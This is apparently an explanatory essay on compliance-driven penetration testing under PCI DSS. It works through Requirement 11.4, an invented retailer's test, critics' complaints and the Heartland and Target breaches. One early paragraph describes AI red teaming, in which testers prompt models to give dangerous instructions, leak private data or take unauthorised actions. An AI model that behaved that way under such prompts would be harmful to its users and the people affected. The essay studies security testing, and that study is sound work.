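# Penetration testing done for compliance: the complaints, the fixes, and what they offer AI red teaming

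## What does a standard such as PCI DSS require of a penetration test?

In a penetration test, a tester with the owner's written permission tries to break into a computer system. The tester looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, then exploits some of them to show that the danger is real. Some organisations commission a test to find out how secure their systems are, but many others do so because someone else requires it. A compliance test is a penetration test commissioned mainly to satisfy a standard, a regulator, an insurer or a customer.

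PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, is a familiar source of such demands. It binds organisations that store, process or transmit card data. Visa, Mastercard and other card brands founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain it, but the Council does not enforce it. Under the Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the card brands and the acquirers (the banks that handle merchants' card payments) decide who must comply and who must prove it. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has also long made a penetration test part of its assessment. SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's controls, does not prescribe a test in the same way, but auditors and customers commonly expect one.

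Security practitioners have complained for years that compliance tests are narrow, predictable and easy on the paying client, and some people now have similar worries about the testing of AI models. These complaints are easier to judge after reading the PCI DSS requirements, which are stricter than their reputation in some places and looser in others.

### Scans, penetration tests and red teams

People often confuse a penetration test with a vulnerability scan, so the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) included a table that distinguishes the two, and the 2017 version kept it. A scan relies mostly on automated tools, takes seconds or minutes per machine, and produces a list of potential weaknesses ranked by a standard severity score. A penetration test is mainly manual, takes days or weeks, and produces a description of each weakness the tester verified,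 including how and how far an attacker could exploit it.

A scanner only reports weaknesses, while a penetration tester tries to exploit them. For example, a scanner might report that a server runs outdated software. A penetration tester would use that software to get into the server, find a password there, and try it on a neighboring database. In its commentary on the current standard, the PCI Security Standards Council says that scanning alone is not a penetration test, and that a test is inadequate if the tester only tries to exploit what a scan found.

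A cyber red-team exercise mainly tests the defenders. A team imitates a particular kind of attacker and pursues a goal, such as reaching the payments system, by whatever route works, often including deceptive emails to staff. Most of the client's security staff do not know the exercise is under way. It typically runs for weeks or months and produces an account of the attack and of what the defenders noticed and how they responded. It can miss many weaknesses because the team needs only one way in. A threat-led test is a red-team exercise that targets live systems and uses a scenario shaped by intelligence about real attackers, usually under a regulator's supervision.

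AI red teaming takes its name and some of its attitude from earlier red teaming. It is adversarial testing of an AI model or system for harmful behaviour, misuse or security weaknesses. Testers write prompts, or build software that writes them, to get a model to give dangerous instructions, reveal private data or take actions that its user never authorised. The work can take days or months. It usually produces a collection of successful attacks, often with a success rate, because a model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. The developer, the company that builds the model, has the same role as the client in a penetration test.

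### An invented retailer

The scope of a compliance test sets which systems and methods it includes or excludes and how much time it allows. Under PCI DSS, scope starts with the cardholder data environment, meaning the people, processes and technology that store, process or transmit card data. The PCI Security Standards Council says this environment also includes any component with unrestricted connections to those systems. The standard also applies to anything outside the environment that could affect the security of the card data.

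A hypothetical retailer has 2,000 machines. Forty of them, including tills, payment servers and the firewall around them, make up its cardholder data environment. Another is a directory server, which holds the whole company's accounts and passwords and controls logins to every machine, including those 40. The other 1,959 are office laptops, warehouse computers and the like.

The firewall provides segmentation, which means it isolates the cardholder data environment from the rest of the network. PCI DSS does not require segmentation, but the Council strongly recommends it and lists a smaller and cheaper assessment among the benefits. Without it, the retailer would have a "flat" network and all 2,000 machines would fall under the standard.

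The directory server is in scope even though it stores no card numbers, because an intruder who controlled it could create an account on any payment machine. The Council lists authentication servers, which include directory servers, among its examples of systems in scope. Under the standard, each of the remaining 1,959 machines is out of scope only if it is isolated well enough that an attacker who took it over still could not affect the security of the card data. This condition is awkward for the retailer because every office laptop communicates with the directory server all day. The retailer believes the server's own defences would stop an attacker from getting any further than a hijacked laptop. That may be right, but someone has to test it by trying to get past those defences.

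### Requirement 11.4, clause by clause

The current version of PCI DSS is 4.0.1, from June 2024. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) gave stakeholders from 3 June to 20 July 2026 to comment on it, and the Council's *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1* describes this as the start of the standard's next iteration. Requirement 11.4 covers penetration testing in seven clauses.

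Requirement 11.4.1 obliges the client to define, document and use a testing methodology. So the client writes the method for testing its own defences, but the PCI Security Standards Council fixes a good deal of the content:

- The approach must be one that the industry accepts. The Council's examples are an open manual called OSSTMM and the testing programmes of OWASP, a non-profit group that works on software security.
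- Tests must cover the whole perimeter of the cardholder data environment and the critical systems, from inside and outside the network.
- Tests must cover applications, including at least the coding flaws that Requirement 6.2.4 lists, and also operating systems and network components.
- Tests must check segmentation and any other control that shrinks the scope.
- The client must consider the threats and vulnerabilities of the past 12 months, document how it assesses and addresses the risk from what the tester finds, and keep the results and the record of repairs for at least 12 months.

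For testing from "inside", the tester must work within the cardholder data environment and also attack it from the client's other internal networks. The 2015 guidance did not require tests from within the environment.

Requirements 11.4.2 and 11.4.3 cover internal and external tests in nearly identical words. Each kind must take place at least once every 12 months (365 days, or 366 in a leap year) and again after any significant upgrade or change to infrastructure or applications. A client that misses the date does not automatically fail, provided it already has a documented process for catching missed dates and follows it by testing as soon as possible.

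"Significant change" is more elastic. The Council lists six sorts of event that a client must at least evaluate:

- new hardware, software or networking equipment in the cardholder data environment
- replacements or major upgrades there
- changes in how card data flows or where it sits
- changes to the environment's boundary or to the scope of the assessment
- changes to supporting infrastructure, with directory services as one of the examples
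- changes of outside supplier

If the invented retailer replaces its directory server, it must therefore decide for itself whether a new test is due. That decision stands at least until an assessor reviews it.

The same two clauses require the tester, who may be an outside firm or an employee, to be qualified and organisationally independent. Neither clause defines "qualified", but the PCI Security Standards Council's commentary suggests looking at certifications and past experience, without requiring any particular certificate. The tester need not be a Qualified Security Assessor (a firm the Council has approved to judge whether clients meet the standard) or an Approved Scanning Vendor (a firm it has approved to run external scans). Oddly, according to the Council's 2017 guidance, external vulnerability scans need an approved vendor even though they are largely automatic, while the penetration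 test doesn't need one even though it depends so much on individual skill.

Organisational independence also has a narrow meaning, since the tester must be independent of the target's managers but not of the client. The standard's glossary defines it as a structure with no conflict of interest between those who carry out an activity and those who assess it, for example because the assessors are separate from the management of the environment they assess. A member of the retailer's own staff could test the payment servers as long as he did not answer to the people who run them. According to the 2017 guidance, the firm that performs the PCI DSS assessment may also do the penetration test, unless it helped to install, maintain or support the target systems.

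Under Requirement 11.4.4, the client must correct the exploitable weaknesses that the tester finds and then have the testing repeated to verify the corrections. The corrections follow the client's own ranking of risk, so the client has a large say in what gets fixed first. The retest is still a safeguard, because the client cannot meet the requirement by promising to fix the weaknesses later.

Under Requirement 11.4.5, any client that relies on segmentation must test every segmentation control at least once every 12 months and after any change to those controls. Requirement 11.4.6 shortens the interval to six months for service providers, the companies that handle or protect card data on behalf of others. The PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) confirms that the gap may not exceed six months and that, here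 too, the tester needs independence but no accreditation. The Council says the interval is shorter for service providers because their networks are larger and change more often, and because a break-in at one provider can expose many of its customers.

Requirement 11.4.7 covers providers whose customers share the same infrastructure, as in cloud computing. These providers must either let customers run penetration tests promptly or show them evidence that comparable external testing has taken place. Without this rule, a provider might forbid tests for fear that one customer's tester would disturb the others. The requirement was only a recommendation until 31 March 2025.

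Clients with mature risk management may instead use what the Council calls the customised approach, which lets them meet a requirement's stated objective by different means. This approach requires more documentation, and the assessor has to devise a way of checking the means the client chose. For internal and external penetration tests, the objective sets no fixed interval and requires testing only as often as new attacks and threats make necessary.

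Requirement 11.4 does not oblige the tester to find anything. In its commentary, the Council says that a penetration test has no pass or fail, that the best outcome is a list of weaknesses the client did not know about, and that a test that finds nothing usually reflects badly on the tester. But such commentary is not binding, so a report with no findings can satisfy the requirement while leaving the client with nothing to fix.

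### From the scoping call to the signed form

Suppose the retailer's acquirer insists on a full yearly assessment by a Qualified Security Assessor. The retailer, not the acquirer, hires and pays the assessor, as well as a tester from a different firm. Requirement 11.4 does not cover payment, but this is how the market usually works.

Before the test begins, the retailer has to confirm its scope. It traces where card data goes and lists every system that, if compromised, could endanger the cardholder data environment. The list has 41 machines, and the assessor will check it later.

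The scoping call comes next. The PCI Security Standards Council's 2017 guidance recommends that the client, the tester and any assessor all take part. The retailer is responsible for defining the cardholder data environment and the critical systems, and the others can question its list. The guidance gives authentication servers as an example of critical systems but leaves the definition to each client, since every environment is different. GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*, a security vendor's commentary on version 4.0 of the standard, likewise treats systems outside the cardholder data environment as critical if they could affect its security. On that reading, the directory server belongs in the test. A retailer in a hurry might still leave it out, and if nobody questioned the omission, its tester would have 40 targets.

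This retailer puts the server on the list. It also gives the tester a network diagram, a chart of how card data flows, and a list of the network segments it regards as isolated. In most PCI DSS tests, the tester knows some or all of the design in advance, because a tester who starts from nothing may need more time and money to meet the requirement. The client and tester then agree on written rules of engagement, which authorise the test and state what the tester may do and when, and whom to tell.

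The test takes two weeks. The tester attacks whatever the payment systems expose to the internet, such as the connection a supplier uses to maintain the tills. From a desk in the office, the tester attacks the 40 machines and the directory server, and sends probes from the office segments to check whether the firewall blocks them. The tester also works from inside the cardholder data environment. The other 1,959 machines serve as places to attack from, but nobody examines them for weaknesses. Nobody sends the staff a fraudulent email either, because PCI DSS does not require tests of whether people can be fooled. The tester directly attacks about 2 per cent of the retailer's machines.

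On the fourth day the tester guesses the password of an old backup account on the directory server, uses it to become an administrator, and logs in to a payment server. The firewall has worked correctly, since it has to let logins through. A scan might well have missed this, because each machine was up to date and the weakness was in the route between them.

The tester delivers a report to the retailer, whose security staff read it first. They decide how serious each finding is and which to fix first. They delete the backup account, and the retailer pays the tester to come back and confirm that the route is closed.

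Following the standard's testing procedures, the assessor then examines the documented methodology, the scope of work and the results, and interviews staff about the tester's qualifications and independence. The assessor doesn't have to repeat any of the attacks, but must judge whether the retailer defined its scope accurately and whether the segmentation justifies leaving out the 1,959 machines. This makes the assessor the main outside check on a list the retailer drew up itself.

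If the assessor finds everything in order, they complete a detailed Report on Compliance, and both the retailer and the assessor sign a much shorter Attestation of Compliance. (A smaller merchant may fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead, if the acquirer allows it.) The retailer sends the acquirer the attestation and any other documents the acquirer's programme requires, but keeps the tester's report unless the acquirer asks for it. The acquirer learns from the attestation that the retailer meets the standard, but learns nothing about the backup account.

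## What do critics say is wrong with tests done for compliance?

In March 2007 the magazine *Information Security* ran a debate on the value of penetration testing between Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, and Marcus Ranum, the inventor of the proxy firewall. Schneier (2007), in *Is Penetration Testing Worth it?*, took the milder side. He thought a test was worth buying if the client was going to fix what the tester found, or needed a frightening report to get a bigger budget from the boss. He told everyone else, free of charge, that they were vulnerable. One reader of his blog joked that both sides thought penetration testing was "an expensive waste of time". Ranum also regarded the payment card rules as a guarantee of work for testers, and the working tester who blogs as raesene (2007) agreed with him.

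Testers, clients and analysts have added to the criticism ever since, and it mixes five separate complaints. Clients limit the scope to what will pass. Tests are short and happen on known dates. The client chooses the tester and pays for the test. Testers imitate other testers instead of attackers. Even a good test measures the wrong thing. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. Nearly all the evidence for the complaints is professional experience, with few numbers, and many of the critics sell either tests or an alternative to them.

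### Cutting the scope to what will pass

Micah Zenko wrote in his book *Red Team* (2015) that a penetration test compelled by regulators or insurers usually ends up as a "perfunctory, check-the-box exercise, scoped as narrowly as possible". Brent Michel's *The Validity of Penetration Tests* (2017) quoted that line and added cases from his own work. Michel was a tester at Coalfire, which also assesses clients for compliance, so he was criticising a business his employer was in. He had seen scopes that left out the critical systems governing access, and some that ruled out basic methods of attack. In the most drastic case, two IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on a network) were taken to represent the security of an entire cloud infrastructure. According to Michel, providers still got their accreditation in such cases, and some were baffled when testers with a wider scope later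 broke into the accredited system.

If the invented retailer had left its directory server off the list, the 40 payment machines might well have passed, and the old backup account would still have been there for an intruder to use.

Assume Breach (2009), a blog by a former tester who had gone on to hire testers, says that very large online retailers told the writer they were limiting the scope of tests because they knew a tester would find too much. They said they could not fix everything and stay in business, and that they would be liable for fixing any weaknesses listed in a report. Schneier raised the same concern. He asked readers to imagine an opposing lawyer asking why they had paid to document their weaknesses and then not fixed them, and he suggested that the safest thing to do with the report was probably to read it and then shred it.

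One of his readers, Stacy Bresler, thought this was bad advice. Bresler argued that a company that had deliberately avoided looking would seem at least as negligent in court, while a company with a written record of which risks it accepted, and why, could show that it had considered them. Bresler may be right about the law, but fear of the report is enough to make a client cut the scope, and the online retailers were evidently afraid of it.

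Some scopes are narrow by mistake. Michel says that the people who set the scope often don't understand what the system contains, or discover only after the test that they drew the boundary in the wrong place. A narrow scope can also be sensible. Schneier wanted to restrict tests to the most commonly exploited critical weaknesses, because a client really has to fix those. This is nearly the opposite of what the online retailers were doing. The tester who blogs as raesene disagreed with Schneier, arguing that a patch-management tool finds such weaknesses far more reliably.

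A test of two addresses would not meet the coverage rules in PCI DSS unless the cardholder data environment were tiny. It is harder to catch a directory server that was left out of the test, because the client writes the list of critical systems.

### Short tests on known dates

McGraw, who ran the technical side of a software-quality consultancy, complained in a July 2005 magazine column that consultants worked in a "time-boxed" manner, spending a small, fixed amount of time on each test. Assume Breach put the typical limit at 40 hours, within a window the client chose. That leaves no room for extensive manual work, deep analysis or taking software apart to see how it works.

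The invented retailer paid for a longer test of two weeks. If one tester worked 80 hours on 41 machines, each machine got less than two hours, and some of that time went on learning how the network fitted together. SANS, a security training organisation, similarly argues that testers who get only a few weeks with an application may never properly understand it, so they are bound to miss important parts. Attackers can take longer. SecureState (2009), a testing firm's blog, reproduces the argument that a dedicated hacker who works eight hours a day for a month will get into anything, though the firm thought the reasoning flawed.

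A commenter on a 2010 post by the analyst firm Securosis accused one company of offering an even shorter test, two days' work for $2,000, whatever the size of the network. The commenter argued that a real penetration test has no time limit, because the result is how long the testers take to get in. One of Schneier's readers had proposed comparing these times across tests, reasoning that if the same testers need 30 minutes to reach a system now and 20 hours six months later, the defences have improved. A test that stops at 40 hours can still record a quick break-in, but it can't distinguish a system that would have taken 41 hours to break into from one that would have taken a year.

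A yearly two-week test shows what the network was like for about 4 per cent of the year, and everyone involved knows the dates in advance. Timing is also a problem for new software, because companies often leave the penetration test until just before launch. By then, McGraw wrote, the time and money for repairs have mostly gone. SANS adds that a team under pressure to launch has a strong incentive to tell the testers as little as possible.

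Nobody can test a large system exhaustively, however. A client can help the tester cover more in the same time by sharing inside knowledge. McGraw wanted testers to start from the system's architecture and an analysis of its risks, and SANS would hand over nearly everything, including the source code if the tester wants it. Most PCI DSS tests already give the tester some of the design, so two weeks is less inadequate than it sounds. McGraw was also writing about application tests in general, which clients kept short because they were expensive. A mandate makes the problem of short tests worse mainly by setting a minimum, since a client who only wants to comply has no reason to buy more testing than that.

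### The client picks the tester and pays

Michel compares a company that chooses and pays its own auditor to a schoolchild who marks their own homework and gets excellent marks until somebody else marks the final exam. He took the comparison from Zenko's book. He concluded that the body responsible for a standard should ideally carry out the audits itself.

The comparison needs some care because Michel uses "auditor" loosely, and assessors and testers can please a client in different ways. An assessor can accept a doubtful scope, while a tester can look less hard or stop early. McGraw worried about testers, and asked who would know if one withheld an interesting result, since finding one or two holes seems to satisfy most customers. He was writing about former criminals working as consultants, but an honest tester who wants to be rehired next year faces a milder form of the same temptation.

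The blog Assume Breach says some clients want "Credibility but not competence", meaning a tester with a strong reputation who won't do too good a job. If they can't find one, they look for a service so standardised that it only produces the usual findings about missing patches. The blog compares this to financial auditing before the collapses of Enron and Lehman Brothers, where the audited company paid the auditor.

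Yet the payer's influence favours a clean report only when the payer wants one. A security manager who wants a bigger budget hopes for the "big, scary report" that Schneier lists among the good reasons for a test. Testers also enjoy breaking in and take professional pride in it. A client who buys a test only for compliance does want a clean report, but even that client's tester may be the most independent person available. Kelly (2007) wrote on a mailing list for penetration testers that a test seemed to be the only outside check many organisations ever got, and that their own system administrators had a vested interest in the status quo.

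### A market for lemons

A client who does want a thorough test has to be able to recognise one. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example, and Schneier applied the argument to security products in a May 2007 essay, "A Security Market for Lemons". Sellers know whether a car is a lemon (a bad one), but buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and the next-best cars disappear too. Thinkst's *Penetration Testing considered Harmful Today*, the annotated slides of a 2011 talk by the security researcher Haroon Meer at the London conference 44CON, describes testing firms as an almost perfect example of this problem.

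As an invented example, suppose a thorough test costs 60 to supply and is worth 100 to the client, while a shallow one costs 10 and is worth 15. A client who could tell the two apart might pay 80 for the thorough test, and both sides would gain. But if clients can't tell, and expect half the tests on offer to be thorough, they will pay at most 57.5, the average of 100 and 15. Thorough testers would lose money at that price, so they either leave the business or start doing shallow work. Eventually clients realise that only shallow tests remain and offer 15 at most. Each sale then produces a combined gain of 5 for tester and client, instead of the 40 a thorough test would have produced.

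More trusting clients would not solve the problem. If they expected 60 per cent of tests to be thorough, they would offer up to 66, and a thorough tester could stay in business with a margin of 6. But a shallow tester could charge the same 66 and keep 56, so every firm would have a strong reason to do less work.

Some testers' accounts fit this model well. In Netragard's *What you don't know about compliance*, Adriel Desautels, who runs a testing firm, complains that most of his competitors advertise compliance tests as top-quality work and so attract customers who actually want security. A more recent Netragard article claims that many customers can no longer tell a real test from a scanner's output in a binder. Netragard profits if people believe this. Its account of prices fits the model rather badly, because it says compliance tests typically cost more than thorough ones. Desautels says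 firms charge for every IP address on the list, including addresses with no live machine behind them. Customers who pay more for a worse test are badly informed, but in Akerlof's model the thorough sellers leave because the price is too low.

Schneier's remedy for a lemons market is a signal that lets buyers tell good from bad, such as a warranty or the opinion of an independent mechanic. Such a signal would not change what a client buys if the client wants only the certificate. Suppose the retailer needs the certificate to keep taking card payments and values it at 200, but cares nothing about security, and either test will earn the certificate. If both tests sell at cost, the thorough one leaves the retailer 140 better off and the shallow one 190. The retailer knows exactly what each test contains and buys the shallow one, so a reliable public rating of testers would only help it find the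 shallow firms faster.

Clients can choose a shallow test without being cynical, because part of the loss from stolen card numbers falls on banks and cardholders. If the retailer bears half the loss, a thorough test is worth 50 to the retailer and a shallow one 7.5. The thorough test costs 50 more but gives the retailer only 42.5 more in protection, so buying it makes no sense for the retailer, even though the extra protection is worth 85 to everyone combined.

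Desautels says that roughly 80 per cent of the businesses that approach his firm want "a simple check in the compliance box". This is one vendor's impression of its own enquiries, but the online retailers in Assume Breach behaved the same way. They even considered a thorough test worse than none, because its findings would create liabilities. They also wanted a tester with a good name, to impress auditors and customers. Schneier says that buyers rely on reputation as a signal when they choose for themselves, whereas these retailers wanted it to show to others.

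One reply to these critics is that without the requirement, many clients would buy no test at all. In 2007, the blogger raesene was constantly surprised by how many companies selling web-based products had never had a test. A year later, raesene (2008) named compliance as a main reason penetration testing would survive in its existing form. Melson (2007), writing on the same mailing list as Kelly, predicted that the market would last another five to ten years "thanks to regulations like PCI". That forecast was too cautious. SC Media's *Penetration Tests*, the notes to a 2025 podcast interview with the tester Phillip Wylie, reports that nearly every business above a certain size has had at least one test by an outside firm.

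Desautels rejects the idea that a poor test is better than none. He compares the PCI DSS requirement to a safety standard that lets manufacturers test bulletproof vests with squirt guns, and he mentions certified companies that intruders broke into anyway. In the numbers above, though, a shallow test is worth 15 and costs 10, so forcing one on a client who would otherwise do nothing brings a small gain of 5. That gain disappears only if the certificate makes the client, or the people who rely on it, so careless that the harm outweighs the gain. Desautels thinks it does, and says shoddy requirements create a false sense of security.

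### Testers who imitate other testers

Meer argued in his talk that even with a good scope and good testers, a penetration test probably shouldn't be a company's first thought. Early on, he set aside tests with crippled scopes ("only test these 2 IPs") and tests by useless testers, because everyone could already see what was wrong with those.

He based it on the zero-day, a software flaw for which the maker has not yet issued a fix. Meer asked friends in the industry how many good zero-days they would need to get from outside a typical company to its most valuable data. He had guessed three. Almost all of them said one, even though many such companies had been paying for penetration tests for years.

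This matters only if real attackers use zero-days, and Meer argued that they do. In Operation Aurora, the intrusions that led Google to announce a change in its dealings with China, attackers used one against something like 38 companies. Zero-days were also affordable. One researcher had sold a flaw to the US government for $50,000, but Meer put the usual price at $5,000 to $10,000, which is little compared with what a large company spends on security.

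Testers had two answers, and Meer found fault with both. Some said they never needed a zero-day because they always got in without one. Meer objected that this showed the client only how that tester would break in, when the client wanted to know how anyone might. Others brought zero-days and thought a test incomplete without them. Meer replied that, by one specialist's estimate, a zero-day takes about 450 hours to develop, which is more than eleven working weeks and far too long for an ordinary test. The client also learns nothing from a tester's zero-day about the ones other people hold.

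The same gap appears with ordinary methods. One tester gets in with a zero-day, a second through a badly written database query and a reused password, and a third with a phishing email to an employee. Each writes a valid report that misses the other two routes. Testers had set out to emulate attackers, but Meer said "these days we just emulate other pen testers". Their reports, he said, still listed server scan results and seldom mentioned web browsers, which he considered the most vulnerable software on anyone's machine.

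Meer proposed fixing this with a kind of card game. The client and the tester first decide who the likely attacker is and how much that attacker could spend. The tester then receives one "0day card" for each zero-day the attacker could buy. If the attacker has $50,000 and each zero-day costs $10,000, the tester gets five cards. When the tester plays a card on a server, the client hands over control of it and the test continues. Meer also wanted testers to have unlimited cards for moving from a captured machine to its neighbours, because everyone already knows that attackers can do this. A client who doubts that a step is possible can ask the tester to prove it.

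With the cards, a tester doesn't need a real zero-day, and the test can focus on what happens after the first break-in. In the retailer's case, the tester might play a card on an office laptop and then see whether the directory server's defences hold. PCI DSS partly allows for this, since its internal tests start inside the network perimeter, but it has no equivalent of a card for a fully patched server further in.

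SensePost's *Pentesting in the spotlight* (2012) is the fullest reply from a firm that sells tests. SensePost liked the cards and wanted to try them in its own work, but asked why they should cover only zero-days and not also a malicious system administrator, a fraudulent email, a hidden backdoor in bought-in software, or a break-in at a supplier. Any of these could change the result as completely as a zero-day, and most of them normally fall outside a penetration test. SensePost proposed threat modelling instead. The client and the tester model the whole organisation, list everything that might go wrong, rank the list by priority, and use technical attacks to check the risks that can be checked that way.

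SensePost also denied that anyone was offering penetration tests as the solution to insecurity. It compared a test to a cholesterol reading, which measures a danger so that the patient can do something about it, and said most of its own customers used tests as one part of a larger plan. That may well be true of customers who hire a firm with SensePost's interests. But the argument is weak for clients who buy a test for the certificate, because they often have no larger plan.

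Meer's evidence is limited too, because he informally asked friends about companies in general. A reader of Thinkst's blog also suggested that many firms know about zero-days and have decided to accept the risk. Other testers were harsher than Meer. Smith (2012), whose firm simulated specific attackers for its clients, called standard tests "nearly useless" for big businesses and often harmful. Smith added that real testing is expensive and slow.

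The SC Media notes from 2025 say that the average ransomware attack looks very much like the standard penetration test, and that thousands of organisations still fall victim every year. If this is right, testers who copy one another are at least imitating one common kind of real attack. Their clients had been tested against that attack and still fell victim to it, which suggests that the problem lies in what happens after the report arrives.

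### A good answer to the wrong question

Meer agreed that a penetration test suits a company that has already done a lot to secure its network and wants to know whether someone can still take it over. But he thought most clients want to know how to become more secure, and that a test is a poor way to find out. He compared testers to people sent to drain a swamp who get so good at fighting alligators that they forget about the swamp. Asking whether a tester can break into the chief executive's laptop produces a report, while asking how the chief executive can browse the web without endangering the company leads to a cheap and durable solution, such as a separate device for browsing.

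Ranum had been making a cruder version of this argument for years. Langner (2014) reproduces his description of penetration testing, in which an owner who doesn't understand a system hires an outsider, who doesn't understand it either, to attack it and see what happens. Ranum wondered whether this might be "the dumbest thing you've ever heard of". He called the underlying habit "penetrate and patch", an endless round of finding a bug, fixing it, and finding another. Coding Horror's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security*, a summary of his best-known essay, gives his alternative as security that starts from the inside. McGraw agreed about software, writing that finding and fixing a couple of holes makes everybody feel good but may leave the system no more secure than before.

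*Penetration Testing: A Duet* (Geer and Harthorne, 2002) called penetration testing at best "the science of insecurity". One successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but a failed attempt proves very little, because proving the system secure would require listing every way in and ruling each one out. This hardly matters to a client who wants holes to fix, but it matters a good deal when a test produces a certificate. People will read the certificate as evidence of security, even though a test that found nothing is weak evidence of it.

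Defenders of testing mostly accept the logic and say that the purpose is to learn. One of Schneier's readers compared a test to a fire drill. A company learns something useful if it finds that it now deals with a new flaw in a week instead of a month. SANS recommends treating each finding as a sample and having developers look for more, because a tester who finds two examples of a mistake has almost certainly missed others. Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008) went further and argued that penetrate-and-patch, the habit Ranum despised, is essential.

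Some security vendors shared Ranum's preference for building systems properly in the first place. Late in 2008 Brian Chess, whose company Fortify sold tools for reviewing source code, predicted that penetration testing as people knew it would die in 2009 and return as part of preventing bugs. SensePost's *Penetration Testing in 2009* (2008) partly agreed. Almost two years later Securosis found testing still very much alive, but warned that anyone who thought its purpose was to tick a box for an audit had missed the point.

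PCI DSS deals with part of this by requiring repairs and a retest, which addresses Schneier's main worry that nobody acts on the thick report. These requirements would not satisfy Ranum, because they write "penetrate and patch" into a standard. But his alternative is available only to people who can redesign their systems. As raesene pointed out in reply to the 2007 debate, companies also depend on old software and on software from other firms, and often don't know how it was built. A test is then a reasonable way to check for glaring holes. McGraw had doubts about tests, but he valued them for probing a system in its real environment, including its firewall. A review of the payment software's design would not have found the retailer's old backup account.

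## Does passing the test mean a company is safer?

Heartland Payment Systems passed its PCI DSS assessment in April 2008, and Target passed in September 2013. Both American companies lost huge numbers of card details within months. The assessments covered the whole standard, in which the penetration test is one requirement among hundreds, so the two cases are better evidence about assessors than about testers. Target also had a revealing penetration test, but it took place after the theft.

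### Heartland Payment Systems

Heartland processes card payments for merchants. *Change of heart*, Kaplan's magazine profile of its chief executive, Bob Carr, reports that the company handled roughly 100 million card numbers a month at the time of the breach. In late December 2007, intruders attacked one of its websites by SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a box meant for ordinary text, such as a name, so that a badly written site runs them. The faulty code, which dated from the early 2000s, let the intruders into Heartland's corporate network. From there they worked their way into the separate payment network and installed software to copy card numbers in transit.

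The intruders had already been inside Heartland's corporate network for about four months when the company passed its assessment, but accounts differ on how soon afterwards the theft began. Carr said that it began just days later, and also that the gap was a couple of weeks. Kaplan, who gives the most exact dates, wrote that Heartland passed on 30 April 2008 and that the intruders were copying card numbers by mid-May. On those dates, moving between the networks took about four and a half months. Cheney (2010), in *Heartland Payment Systems*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, wrote that it took almost six months, which would put the start of the theft nearer the end of June.

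Heartland discovered the software in January 2009 and disclosed the breach a week later. Its share price fell by more than half, and it lost over $12 million in the first quarter.

Carr put much of the blame on the assessments. In *Making PCI Grade, Missing Big Picture* (American Banker, 2009), he said Heartland had passed six annual audits, none of which found problems that had been there all along. After the breach, a tool that searches for badly stored data also found card details that employees had saved on their own machines for their work, which the audits had missed. In an interview that August, Carr said his assessors' work had been "of no value whatsoever" and that they hadn't known about an attack already used against 300 other companies. He still thought the industry needed the standard.

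Rich Mogull (2009), the founder of Securosis, called this disingenuous in *An Open Letter to Robert Carr, CEO of Heartland Payment Systems*, and compared blaming an assessor for a breach to blaming a financial auditor for the hijacking of an armoured car. An assessor confirms that a company meets a minimum standard at one point in time, using spot checks and what the company reports about itself. A bank can pass an audit one day and leave its vault unlocked the next. Mogull agreed that the standard was flawed, but he thought a chief executive who relied on a yearly assessment to tell whether his company was secure came close to negligence.

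Mogull was right that Heartland was responsible for its own security, but his vault analogy doesn't fit what happened, because Heartland's faulty code had been there through several successful assessments. More frequent assessments could catch a company that falls out of compliance the day after a visit, but when a company passes year after year with the same hole, it suggests that the assessments are too shallow or that the assessors are looking in the wrong place.

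One of Mogull's readers, Mike Katz, asked about the penetration tester instead. The standard already required a yearly test, and Katz thought SQL injection was common enough that a tester should have caught it. Neither Carr's complaints nor Mogull's letter addresses this. The tester may have examined the web form and missed the flaw, or may have never looked at the form because it was part of the corporate network. According to Cheney, Carr concluded that auditors need a wide scope, since the intruders had reached the payment network through another one. The invented retailer's directory server posed the same danger.

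### Target

Intruders broke into Target after it had passed its assessment. The company's chief financial officer, John Mulligan (2014), told senators in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that its systems had passed as recently as September 2013. The following month, Mulligan (2014) added in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, & Transportation* that passing had required Target to meet about 300 requirements. The intruders entered on 12 November, apparently with login details stolen from a heating and air-conditioning contractor. They put malicious software on the tills and took the card data of about 40 million customers who shopped between 27 November and 18 December.

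Target's security staff had seen and evaluated some of the intruders' activity. Mulligan said the company was asking itself hard questions about the staff's judgements. A red-team exercise, unlike an ordinary penetration test, could have tested those judgements beforehand.

On 24 March 2014 two banks, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank, sued Target and Trustwave, the security firm that had also assessed Heartland. American Banker's *Green Bank Withdraws Suit Against Trustwave, Target* reports that they wanted at least $5 million to cover cancelling and replacing cards. Trustwave had told Target that it met the standard, according to Fox Business' *Banks Drop Data-Breach Suit Against Target, Trustwave*. The banks also claimed that Trustwave had monitored Target's network for intrusions, which Trustwave denied. Trustwave's chief executive, Robert McCullen, wrote to customers that the firm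 had nothing to do with the breach.

Both banks withdrew their suit about a week after filing it. Digital Transactions' *Banks That Sued Trustwave and Target Have Second Thoughts and Withdraw Lawsuit* says they gave no reasons and withdrew "without prejudice", which left them free to sue again. The suit therefore ended without a ruling on whether Trustwave had done its job. Carr could not seek a ruling either, because Heartland's contract with Trustwave prohibited it from suing.

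*Inside Target Corp., Days After 2013 Breach* (KrebsOnSecurity, 2015) gave the best look inside Target's network. The journalist Brian Krebs had obtained a confidential report on tests that Verizon carried out for Target between 21 December 2013 and 1 March 2014. Target would neither confirm nor deny that the report was genuine.

According to the report, Verizon's testers found no controls inside the network to stop them from reaching any system, including the tills. They broke into a deli meat scale in one store and used it to communicate with the tills in another. They found weak and default passwords, servers without critical updates, and a file of working login details stored on several machines. Within a week they had cracked 472,308 of the 547,470 passwords they collected, or 86 per cent. Target already scanned its systems thoroughly for vulnerabilities, but its staff had fixed the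 problems slowly or not at all.

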